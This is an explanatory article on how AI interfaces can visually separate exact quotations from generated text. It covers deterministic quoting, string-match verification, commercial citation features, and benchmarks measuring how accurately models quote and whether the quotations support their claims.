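# Visually separating quoted source text from generated text in AI interfaces

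## What quotation marks, quote blocks and citations tell a reader

Many AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, search the web or uploaded documents before they answer. Their answers mix words copied from those sources with words the model wrote. Interface designers can mark the difference with quotation marks, indented quote blocks, coloured backgrounds, highlights, or a panel that shows the source beside the answer. These marks are useful if they help people trust the text only as much as it is reliable, and if they help people catch quotations the model made up.

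An invented case shows the difficulty. Someone uploads the annual review of a small public library and asks how Sunday opening has gone. The review contains this passage:

> Visits rose by 12 per cent in 2025, after the branch began opening on Sundays. Most of the extra visitors were school groups who came on weekdays. We hope Sunday opening will continue if the county renews its grant. Staffing costs rose by £40,000 over the year.

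The assistant replies:

> The annual review states, "Visits rose by 12 per cent in 2025, after the branch began opening on Sundays." The managers add, "We expect Sunday opening to continue." The extra day cost about £40,000 in staffing.¹ Libraries that open on Sundays usually keep their new visitors.

The words about visits are a verbatim quotation, which matches the source exactly. The managers' sentence is an altered quotation because it changes "hope" to "expect" and omits the condition about the grant without an ellipsis. The £40,000 sentence is a paraphrase, the model's restatement in its own words. The small raised numeral is a citation marker that links to the review. The remark about other libraries has no source.

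Someone who sees only the answer could reasonably draw four conclusions that the review doesn't support: that Sunday opening brought in the visitors, that the managers count on it continuing, that Sundays account for the whole £40,000, and that the review backs the remark about other libraries. Both quotations look alike on the screen, and a quotation that appears nowhere in the review would look the same.

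### How a model answers from documents

A large language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words), computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To make a model answer from documents, engineers add a search step before the model generates text. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions in word-for-word quotations. Unless a dataset already supplied the sources, their software collected the text of the top 50 Google results for each question, cut it into snippets of about 1,000 characters and selected the ten most relevant. GPT-4 received the question, the snippets and a few worked examples along with the instruction.

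From that point on, the snippets are part of the text from which the model predicts. The model generates the words after an opening quotation mark by the same process as the words before it. When a source passage is in that text, its next words become very probable, so the model may well copy long stretches perfectly, but nothing in the process guarantees this. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that this is because the decoder, the component that picks the words, produces tokens rather than citations, and the model keeps no map from a stretch of its output back to the documents behind it. Retrieval helps, but the link between a generated claim and a retrieved document remains imperfect.

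Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a sample prompt, *Cite your sources*, that tells the model to find relevant quotes in a company filing and print them before it answers. The model generates these quotes as ordinary output, so Anthropic lists the extra tokens as a drawback of this method. The company recommends a separate feature in which software extracts the cited text, according to Anthropic's *Citations*. The blogger Simon Willison describes a related pattern, deterministic quoting, which guarantees that the quotation shown to the reader is a copy of the source. Worledge and colleagues waited until GPT-4 had finished, then used a string match to compare its quotations with the snippets character by character. This check tied a quotation to its source, which quotation marks alone could not do.

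Systems also differ in when they look for evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with supporting evidence. Of the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve before writing, 20% rely on documents the user supplies, and 4% retrieve during writing. The other 18% write first and search for support afterwards. In that last group, a citation marker may lead to a source that fits the sentence but played no part in producing it.

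### What each way of marking promises

Schreieder and colleagues found six citation styles in this literature:

- In-line citations stand directly after a claim, like the numeral in the library answer.
- Citation reports list the references separately, alongside the answer.
- Passage displays show only the text that the system retrieved or used.
- Narrative citations work the source into the sentence, as "from the annual review" does.
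- Highlight gradients colour related words in the answer and in the evidence to show the source's influence.
- Quotes place verbatim excerpts inside the answer.

In-line citations appear in 62% of the studies. That figure reflects what researchers had built as of a literature search in February 2025, not what readers see most often or understand best. The cited evidence is a whole document in 43% of the studies, a paragraph in 40%, a single sentence in 12% and individual tokens in 2%, so a reader who follows a typical link still has to search for the relevant line.

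Quotation marks have the most definite meaning of any mark an interface can use: the source contains these words. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false legal citations, applies that meaning as a rule. Only words inside the marks count as quoted, an ellipsis permits only omission, and the whole sentence fails if any visible part of the quotation is missing from the court's opinion. The word "expect" would be enough to make the library managers' sentence fail.

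A quote block signals the same thing through layout. W3C's web standard, *The blockquote element*, requires the content to come from another source, and allows cuts and added context in the conventional manner, which in English means square brackets. Browsers, however, display whatever the page's author puts there. Korpela (2013) complained on a standards mailing list that no checker could enforce the requirement and that most blocks on the web did not hold quotations. Chat interfaces are no stricter. In those that use Markdown, a model can produce a quote block by starting a line with ">".

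Coloured backgrounds and highlights have no settled meaning. A yellow background might mark copied words, a strong influence from the source, a doubtful claim or an important one. Suppose the assistant had shaded both library quotations. If the shading means "the model presents this as a quotation", it is correct for both but adds nothing to the quotation marks. If it means "software has compared this with the source", it is false for one of them. The reader needs a legend to know which meaning the designer intended.

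A citation marker tells a reader that a source exists and that it supports the statement. Software can guarantee that the source exists without guaranteeing that it supports the statement. *SpheriCity* (2026) describes an assistant for sustainability experts whose citations come from data attached to the retrieved passages, so the model cannot invent them. The paper acknowledges that the model may still misrepresent or overgeneralise those passages. The £40,000 sentence has this defect, because its marker leads to a real passage about staffing costs that never connects them with Sundays.

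Readers may take the marker itself as reassurance. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) warn in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that a citation beside a text makes users more likely to trust the text, although few will check every citation. The paper is an opinion piece that relies on older work about how people treat references, so it gives a reason to run experiments on AI interfaces but doesn't report results from any.

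A source panel implies less about the answer than quotation marks, quote blocks or citations do. It shows only that the system found a passage, and the reader has to compare that passage with the answer. But it also gives the reader the most evidence for checking the answer. Anyone who looked at the library passage beside the answer could see the words "hope" and "if" and the mention of weekday school groups.

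How much a reader has to check depends on the kind of wording. Worledge and colleagues define a strict paraphrase as conveying the same information as the quotes it cites. An "entailed" sentence conveys no more than those quotes but may drop or condense material, while an "abstractive" one may add uncited claims. The £40,000 sentence is abstractive because it adds the link to Sundays. They argue that a reader need only check that a quotation is not out of context, but must also check any rewriting for faithfulness. The argument is sound for exact quotations, but a reader who applied it to the managers' sentence would skip the faithfulness check, which was the one that mattered there.

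### The older rule: Masson v. New Yorker

Readers bring expectations about quotation marks from books and newspapers. The U.S. Supreme Court stated those expectations carefully in a libel case, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a long, unflattering article by the journalist Janet Malcolm, much of it in what she presented as his own words. Six passages reached the Court, and none appeared in identical form in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. In the best-known passage, Masson tells Malcolm that two senior colleagues regarded him as "like an intellectual gigolo". On the tape, he says only that he was too junior for important analysts to be seen with. Malcolm maintained that some of their conversations had not been recorded.

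Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, said that quotation marks generally tell readers they are seeing the speaker's words verbatim rather than "a paraphrase or other indirect interpretation by an author". Quoting gives the statement authority and lets readers judge the speaker for themselves instead of relying on the writer's description. Context can show that a quotation isn't verbatim, as in a docudrama or an obviously hypothetical conversation, but Malcolm's article gave readers no such indication. The lower court had protected the altered quotations as "rational interpretations" of what Masson said, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach. Writers have some latitude to interpret an ambiguous source when they paraphrase it, but using quotation marks is a claim to report what the speaker said.

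The Court nevertheless declined to treat every changed word as a falsehood. As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm knowingly or recklessly published something false, and the majority held that even a deliberate alteration meets that test only if it materially changes the meaning. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", but on the tape he said he "just liked it". The Court found that difference immaterial and sent the other five passages back for further proceedings. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the materiality test too lenient. They argued that attributing words to someone who the writer knows never spoke them is already a knowing falsehood, and that a writer unsure of the wording can leave the quotation marks off. Masson eventually lost when a second jury found some of the statements false and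 one defamatory, but not reckless enough for libel, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

The case is good evidence of what the convention means but rather weak evidence of how people use it, because the "reasonable reader" is a legal standard that nobody measured. The majority also tolerated changes partly because rambling speech is hard to turn into print. An assistant that has its source as text doesn't face that difficulty, so it makes sense to hold AI quotations to the stricter test, under which any unmarked change of wording makes a quotation altered, and to ask separately whether the change matters. Swapping "just liked it" and "it sounded better" would be a harmless alteration, but replacing "hope" with "expect" and removing the condition would not.

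### Exactness, support and context

It is easy to confuse three questions about a quotation: whether it is exact, whether it supports the claim it accompanies, and whether it is fair to its context.

The library's sentence about visits is quoted exactly, and it supports the claim that visits rose by 12 per cent. It does not show that Sunday opening caused the rise, although the word "after" suggests this. Used as an account of how Sundays went, it also misrepresents the review, whose next sentence credits weekday school groups. Kennedy made the same point about journalism, that even an exact quotation can distort the speaker's meaning when taken out of context. One of Masson's complaints was similar. Malcolm showed him rejecting a plea that he keep silent because silence was "the honorable thing". According to the recording, the other man also suggested that silence would save face and might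 lead to reinstatement. Leaving out those inducements makes Masson appear to reject honour itself.

The three questions need different kinds of checking. Ordinary software can check whether a quotation is exact by comparing it with the source text, if it has the source. Checking whether the quotation supports the claim takes judgement about what the quoted words establish, and checking whether it is fair requires reading beyond them. So a tick that means "wording checked" can be accurate and still mislead readers who take it to mean "claim checked".

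### Calibration, overreliance and miss rate

Researchers need measures of trust and error to find out whether a display helps. Calibration is how closely users' confidence in a text matches how often it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, treat overreliance as the behaviour of accepting a wrong output, not as a feeling. Users may overrely because they trust the output or because they want to save time, so even a doubtful user can do it. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers or false quotations that users accept as sound.

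In a hypothetical set of 100 quotations, 90 are exact and 10 are altered or fabricated. One reader feels 90% sure of each and accepts them all. This reader is perfectly calibrated on average, but the miss rate, the share of false quotations accepted, is 100%. If a coloured block around every quotation makes the same reader feel 99% sure, confidence exceeds accuracy by nine percentage points and the miss rate stays the same. A second reader opens the sources and rejects 8 of the 10 false quotations but also, through haste, 9 of the 90 exact ones. The miss rate falls to 20%, but this reader shows some underreliance, the opposite error of rejecting sound output. Someone who rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero but get no use from the assistant, so the miss rate means little without a count of the exact quotations rejected.

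The first reader lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct from incorrect in individual cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both qualities in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read explanations from older OpenAI and Google models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They tended to overestimate it. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, so presentation alone can make readers' trust a poorer match for reliability.

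A visual signal can also lower readers' trust in fabricated text, at least when the signal is accurate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, showed 81 people true and fabricated texts. With no signal, readers rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true texts 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a display showed how densely each text was filled with verified claims, they rated the true texts 4.15 points higher than the fabrications. But the experimenters had set the display by hand so that it was always correct. When they computed the score automatically for 200 answers, it separated hallucinated answers from sound ones barely better than chance (0.535, where 0.5 is chance).

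Their display graded the evidence behind a text but did not mark quoted words. No published experiment appears to have shown readers the same answer with verbatim text marked in different ways and counted the fabricated quotations they missed.

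## How software can guarantee that a displayed quotation is exact

An interface can guarantee an exact quotation only if ordinary software controls the wording. In one of the two main designs, the model identifies a passage and software copies it from the stored source. In the other, the model writes the quotation and software compares it with the source before the reader sees it. Either design can keep the displayed wording exact even when the model makes a copying mistake.

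### Copying the passage from the source

Matt Yeung (2024), who works at the medical-device designer Invetech, calls the copying design deterministic quoting. The basic version adds a lookup to an ordinary retrieval system:

1. Software cuts the documents into paragraph-sized chunks and gives each one a unique reference.
2. The model receives the relevant chunks with their references, and an instruction to quote whole chunks inside special tags.
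3. The model writes its answer. Wherever it quotes, it gives the reference followed by the text of the chunk.
4. Software throws away the model's version of that text, which may contain errors, and keeps the reference.
5. Software looks up the reference. If it exists, the stored chunk appears in the answer on a blue background with a link to the document. If it doesn't, the model invented it and the quotation is invalid.

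In the library example, the altered sentence "We expect Sunday opening to continue" could not have appeared in the blue box, because the software would have discarded it and printed the whole passage from the review.

Yeung compared this design with a standard retrieval system on 60 items from a private dataset. The blue boxes contained no invented text, as the design guarantees. Errors in the prose outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92% and the share of questions answered from 83% to 88%, but with 60 items those gains amount to about one and three answers, respectively. Yeung calls the results preliminary and concludes only that the lookup doesn't seem to make answers worse.

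The lookup can return the wrong text if a reference matches more than one passage. Yeung mentions collections that contain several documents with a section called "Introduction", or several revisions of the same document. If two revisions of a drug guideline share a reference, the software could copy an outdated dose exactly.

SymGen, a system from researchers at MIT, applies the same idea to single values in a table. In the main example in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the model receives the statistics of a basketball game as named fields. Instead of "Portland", it writes the field name, visitor.city, inside double curly brackets. A program then replaces each placeholder with the stored value, and readers can hover over the value to see where it came from. In a user study, SymGen made checking faster but did not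 help readers catch more errors.

A placeholder that matches no field comes out as "undefined", which is easy to spot, but one that names the wrong field is harder to notice. If the model uses the placeholder for a player's rebounds in a sentence about points, the program will insert a real number that makes the sentence false. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* acknowledges that a human checker may miss such a mistake. Such mistakes seem to be rare, at least with basketball statistics. Three of the researchers inspected the placeholders in summaries of 20 games and judged more than 99.5% of them correct for both models tested.

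The same paper also tested skipping the placeholders and searching the finished text for values that appeared in the data. That method linked only 35% to 46% of the values to the right field. The same number can occur in many places in a table of statistics, so finding it there doesn't establish which field it came from. Very short quotations have the same problem.

### What commercial citation features return

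Willison notes that deterministic quoting takes complicated code to build, and that the citation feature for Anthropic's Claude models handles the difficult parts. Software splits a document into sentences, and Claude writes its answer with citations in a fixed format. Software then converts the citations into the text and location of the cited sentences. Anthropic said in its May 2026 documentation that these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

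Claude still writes the answer beside the citation, so that guarantee does not cover it. In one of Anthropic's examples, the answer contains the words "the grass is green" while a separate field holds the source sentence, "The grass is green." The wording matches here, but only the separate field is guaranteed to be an exact quotation, so an interface should put that field's text in a quote block. Some statements may also have no citation, and Anthropic tells developers who extract data with the feature to check that each value has one.

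Other companies' features have similar names but return different things. The table draws on AWS's *DocumentCharLocation* and *CitationSourceContent* for Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's *Retrieval and generation output of RAG Engine*, Cohere's *RAG Citations* and OpenAI's *File search*.

| Feature | What the positions refer to | Source wording the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citations | Characters in a plain-text source, or pages of a PDF | The cited sentences |
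| AWS, Bedrock citations | Characters in the source | The cited text |
| Google Cloud, RAG Engine | Characters in the model's answer | The whole retrieved chunk |
| Cohere, RAG citations | Characters in the model's answer | The document snippet |
| OpenAI, file search | A point in the model's answer | None, unless the developer asks for the search results |

Cohere explains that its "start" and "end" values locate the supported claim in the model's reply, so a developer who took them for positions in the source would mark the model's own words as a quotation. OpenAI's "index" is also easy to misread. An engineer named Steve confirmed on the company's forum that it gives the position of the citation marker in the answer. Google's feature gives the developer a real passage to display but doesn't identify which part of it supports the answer.

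Developers can also build the lookup themselves. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends that the model emit a source ID and that software work out what to display. The guide's sample code for reading these IDs checks only that they have the right form, so an invented ID in that form would pass. The developer still has to compare each ID with the list of sources that the system supplied.

### Checking a quotation the model wrote

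In the other design, the model's own wording can reach the screen, so the quotation's exactness depends on the check. Asking the model to quote exactly can't replace that check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told fourteen models to back clinical answers with verbatim quotes. Most did so for over 90% of their claims, but the paper warns that "an instruction is not a guarantee".

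Requiring a fixed output format doesn't help either. *Verbatim Citation Retrieval from Unstructured Documents*, an anonymous technical disclosure from 2025, asserts that making a model fill in a form with its quotations ensures they are exact. A form can require text in a field called "quote", but it can't check that text against the source, so the model could still replace "hope" with "expect".

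Comparing the quotation with the source can. Suppose that another page of the library's review contains this sentence:

> The trustees do not at present support closing the reading room on Mondays.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept a quotation if it matches the cited section exactly, if it matches after software removes differences in capitals, minor symbols and formatting (a normalised match), or if it matches apart from an ellipsis in the middle. The table applies similar rules, with each column adding to the one before it. For a normalised match, software converts both texts to lower case, strips the punctuation and searches again. For a quotation with an ellipsis, it splits the quotation at the dots, finds the first part in the source and looks for the rest after it.

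| Quotation | Exact match only | Also normalised | Also with ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The trustees do not at present support closing the reading room on Mondays" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "the trustees do not, at present, support closing the reading room on Mondays" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "The trustees do not … support closing the reading room on Mondays" | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "The trustees do not at present support closing the reading room on Sundays" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
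| "The trustees do … support closing the reading room on Mondays" | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The Sundays version changes one word and correctly fails under every rule. The last quotation reverses the trustees' position but passes, because all its words appear in the source in the right order and an ellipsis marks the gap. The software treats cutting "not at present" the same as cutting "at present", though even the shorter cut hides that the trustees may change their minds. A designer who allows ellipses therefore needs another safeguard, such as showing the full sentence on demand or having a person review any quotation that omits a negative.

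Rules that are too strict reject genuine quotations. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of questions about Canadian law, reports that the model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text between. Lawyers quote this way too, but searching for the whole string would have marked these quotations as fabricated. The software therefore also accepts a quotation if every fragment occurs word for word in the act. As described, this rule doesn't require the fragments to keep their original order, so it is looser than the ellipsis rule in the table.

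A plain search also fails on the bracketed capitals used in legal writing. A lawyer who starts a sentence with a quoted "where" writes "[W]here", so *Who Checks the Citations?* tells the checker to leave that word out of the search. Transcripts cause more trouble. *TimeStampEval* (2025), which tries to find passages from the official record of the U.S. Congress in automatic transcripts, found that exact matching quickly became unworkable. Speech recognition breaks sentences in odd places, and models asked for verbatim text may turn "will not" into "won't".

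An exact quotation can fail a check because of how the system stores the source. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a strict check on 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.12% passed. But the database put a backslash before every quotation mark in the stored text, so quotations containing quotation marks failed even when the model had copied them perfectly. The 9.88% failure rate is therefore not a rate of fabrication.

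Rules that are too loose let altered quotations through. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for assessing how new a research paper's ideas are, accepts quotations by approximate matching. It splits both texts into words and punctuation marks and calculates a similarity of 2M/T, where M is the number of matching items and T is the total number in both texts. Its confidence score depends on this similarity, on how much of the quotation matches and on how close together the matches are. A quotation counts as verified if its score exceeds 0.6. The Sundays quotation shares 12 of its 13 words with the source, so its similarity is 24/26, or 0.92. This rule might be adequate for finding the passage a model was quoting, but readers who saw a tick next to the quotation would think that the trustees had ruled out closing on Sundays.

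If an interface presents quotations as exact, wrongly accepting one is worse than wrongly rejecting one. The software can remove the quotation marks from a rejected quotation or have the model try again, but it shows an accepted one to the reader as exact. Approximate matching is better used to find the passage, so that the software can display the source's words instead of the model's. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a method for checking scientific citations, does only the matching. It tries to match each evidence sentence the model returns to a sentence in the source, first exactly, then by checking whether one sentence contains the other, and finally by word overlap. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's sentences matched nothing. A system that displayed the matched source sentence would have the same guarantee as Yeung's and the same remaining risk of picking the wrong sentence.

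### Training models to quote more

Developers can also train a model to copy more often. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called Quote-Tuning. The model answers each prompt several times, and software measures what share of the 25-character strings in each answer also occur in Wikipedia. (In the library review, "Visits rose by 12 per cen" is a 25-character string.) The software then pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and training on these pairs makes the model more likely to produce higher-scoring answers.

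The score rose from 25.7% to 59.2% when Meta's Llama 2 continued passages from Wikipedia, and from 34.9% to 54.5% when it answered questions. The model worked from memory, without a source document, and also scored somewhat higher on a separate test of truthfulness.

None of this guarantees that any particular quotation is exact. Even in the best case, about 40% of the strings matched nothing in Wikipedia. The score is also an average, so it can hide a damaging change. A 500-character passage contains 476 overlapping strings of 25 characters. Changing one six-letter word in the middle stops 30 of them from matching, so an otherwise perfect copy still scores about 94%, even if the new word reverses the meaning. The researchers acknowledge that the score also doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

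Training a model to quote more can also produce more false quotations. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on legal answers whose quotations had all passed their software check. On 195 test questions, with the relevant act in the prompt, training raised the number of quotations from 57 to 344. The share that the software couldn't trace to the act fell only from 21.1% to 19.5%, so the number of untraceable quotations rose from about 12 to about 67. When the researchers withheld the act, the trained model kept quoting, and 83.2% of its quotations were untraceable. A system that uses such a model needs the software check at least as much as before.

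### When a special visual style keeps its promise

Yeung's blue background is meant to show readers which words the software guarantees are exact, without their having to open a source or know how the lookup works. Yeung reports that users intuitively grasp the difference between the boxes and the model's prose, but gives no figures and doesn't explain how the team learned this. There is good evidence that software can guarantee exact quotations, but this engineering work offers almost none on whether the display helps readers judge more accurately which text to trust or catch more false quotations.

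The guarantee fails if generated text can ever appear in the style reserved for quotations. An ordinary quote block in a chat window can't provide this guarantee, because the model can create one itself. In Yeung's system, the model writes the quote tags, but the lookup replaces whatever text it put between them. This replacement has to happen before the text is displayed. If an interface displayed the answer word by word and drew the blue box as soon as the opening tag arrived, readers would briefly see unchecked text on blue. OpenAI's guide recommends rare Unicode characters as citation markers, so normal text is unlikely to trigger one by accident. But the model generates those characters too, so they don't show that a source is real.

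The model can still put unchecked quotations in its own prose. For example, it could write "We expect Sunday opening to continue", with quotation marks, in the generated text just above a blue box. A reader who has learned that the system quotes accurately might well trust that sentence too. The software can run the string check on these quotations as well and remove the quotation marks from any that fail. Some experiments on debates between AI models go further and label each quotation as verified or unverified.

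Even a style perfectly reserved for exact quotations guarantees only their wording. Yeung notes that the model "may still choose to quote the wrong part of the source material" and that the text around the quotation may still contain hallucinations. Willison (2024), in *Deterministic Quoting*, adds that the chosen quotation may be misleading.

How much context the reader sees depends partly on how much text the software copies. With Yeung's paragraph-sized chunks, the library's reader would have seen the sentence about school groups, while a feature that cites single sentences could display the one about rising visits on its own. OpenAI's guide recommends citing blocks of text in most systems, partly because this is easier for models than citing lines. It also recommends units large enough to make sense on their own.

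The lookup copies the source's text exactly, even if that text is false. Yeung describes the quoted material as "ground truth", which is reasonable for a company's own design standards but not for a web page returned by a search engine.

The most serious weakness is probably that the guarantee doesn't cover the surrounding prose, which usually contains the answer the reader came for. An assistant could write that Sunday opening brought in the library's new visitors and show the full passage from the review below it on a blue background. The quotation would be exact, but the reader would have to read as far as the school groups to find out that the answer was wrong.

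## Benchmarks of whether models quote accurately and whether the quotes support their claims

Benchmarks, which put the same questions to many models and score the answers, can show whether models often misquote or whether most of the risk lies in what they write around accurate quotations. A check on wording matters most if misquotation is common. ALCE, published by Gao and colleagues in 2023, is an influential early benchmark for citations. According to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), it scores citations with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, *Verifiable by Construction*, scores support in a similar way but first checks whether the quoted words are exact.

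### The clinical study

The researchers built a system that answers clinicians' questions from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines. For each subsection, it wrote one question that requires looking up a fact, one about a specific patient and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. Another model picked the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen models compared received the same selection, so differences in search could not affect the scores.

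Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every clinical claim with a marker containing the section's identifier and a short verbatim quotation. The scoring then has four stages:

1. **Claim.** Software removes the markers and splits the answer into sentences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
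2. **Citation.** Software checks whether the claim has a marker. A marker counts only for the nearest claim before it, so a row of citations at the end of an answer leaves the earlier claims without any.
3. **Verbatim check.** Software compares the quotation with the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for marked omissions.
4. **Support.** DeepSeek V4 Flash sees the question, the claim and its exact quotations, and nothing else. It decides whether the quotations support the whole claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

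The table shows results for five of the models. Percentages are shares of each model's claims. The last column also includes claims for which a second search, described below, found better quotations.

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Including better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
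| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 645 of its 658 claims. The judge found that the quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399 and did not support 2. GPT-5.4 attached verbatim quotations to 527 of its 536 claims, and these fully supported 405. Both models quoted verbatim for about 98% of their claims, but GPT-5.4's quotations were about twice as likely to fully support the claim (77% compared with 38%).

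Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, made 345 claims. About 258 had a citation, 195 of those also had a verbatim quotation, and 86 of those had full support. It often added a summary without citations. It also tended to put guideline text directly into its prose, which left many sentences with no claim of their own to score.

### Copying from a document and recalling from memory

Most of the fourteen models copied text accurately. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 citations passed the verbatim check, compared with 69.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66.2% for GPT-4.1 mini. Some failures are genuine quotations, because the software checks only the cited section and rejects text copied from another one. The study doesn't separate altered quotations from fabricated ones, so it can't give a fabrication rate.

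These models were explicitly told to copy exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes software that drafts plans for children with special educational needs. In a small test, the prompt asked models to draw each concern from the parent's own words but didn't require exact copying. Across ten synthetic interviews, GPT-5.4 quoted verbatim in 15 of 32 cases, or 19 if differences in punctuation don't count. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 38 of 40. The language and type of source also differ from the clinical study, so the missing instruction may not fully explain why GPT-5.4 did worse here.

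The analysis procedure may affect quote accuracy too. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) compared how well Microsoft's Copilot and human researchers found themes in research material and illustrated them with quotes. More than half of Copilot's quotes were modified or fabricated, while the human researchers' were typically correct. The study counts a quote as fabricated even if only part of it is missing from the data, so some of the quotes counted as fabricated were probably altered versions of real ones. A reply, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), used a language model in a step-by-step analysis of data from one of the same projects. The model produced 273 quotes, and all 21 in a sample were verbatim. Copilot's result therefore doesn't apply to every system, but with only 21 quotes checked, the model's true error rate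 could still be as high as about 13%.

Models do much worse when they have to recall a source from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and it fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give.

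Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the others were invented. The test was harder than ordinary recall because 50 of the 69 missing references were themselves fabricated, so the models had no original to remember for those. But the scoring was lenient in that no real paper was labeled "fabricated", even if it didn't suit the passage.

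Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a similar problem in computer science. They asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to list papers in various fields, and about half of the 331,809 references were invalid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, so access to a search tool may not be enough to prevent invalid references. In the clinical study, by contrast, the text to be quoted was already in the prompt.

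Naming a paper and copying a sentence are different tasks, so the gap between these error rates doesn't measure the benefit of supplying a document. Still, a reader has much more reason to doubt a reference a model recalled than a quotation it copied from its prompt, but the two can look equally precise on screen.

### What partial support looks like

In one example from the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation it gave supports the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention when to start. In another example, GLM-5.2 gave the doses of two statins and wrote that they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quotation says the drugs can achieve "high-intensity" reductions and are preferred for high-risk patients, but includes neither the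 doses nor the percentage.

Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5's quotations did not fully support, 347 added something that was not in the quotation. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger or more certain, for example by turning "is reasonable" into "should". Nine applied a recommendation to too many people, and five presented an association as a cause. The stronger recommendations resemble the change from "hope" to "expect" in the library example, but a check on quotations would miss them because the change is in the model's own sentence.

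Some claims can't be established by a short quotation, such as the claim that a contract leaves out a subject, which a reader would need the whole contract to confirm. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks legal answers claim by claim, includes an example. An answer states that a contract does not address who owns intellectual property, and it cites a clause about sharing revenue. The checking model marks the claim as unsupported.

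In the same paper, a simple prompt led to the right conclusion on 57.3% of 185 legal questions, but only 38.4% of the answers were right and had citations that all led to retrieved passages. Some of the others only had missing or badly formed citation markers, but a reader can't follow those either.

### How firm the clinical figures are

The 37.1% figure for Claude Opus 5 depends on labels from a judge model, which Zhang and colleagues compared with human labels. Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge model's labels. One agreed with the judge model on 91.4% of the pairs and the other on 88.6%, and they agreed with each other on 91.4%.

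Whenever a person and the judge disagreed, the person gave the claim more credit. Of the 30 pairs that the judge called partly supported, one researcher considered four fully supported, and the other researcher considered five fully supported. If the same proportion of Claude Opus 5's 399 partly supported claims were fully supported, its score would be about 45% to 47%. The sample mixed claims from different models, so this is only a rough guide to the possible error.

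Other judges gave somewhat different rates of full support for the 645 claims with a verbatim quotation: 37.8% from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 38.9% from GPT-5 mini and 29.6% from Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% across all claims when the researchers ran the whole test twice more with the original judge. The exact score is therefore uncertain, but in every version quotations were accurate much more often than they fully supported their claims.

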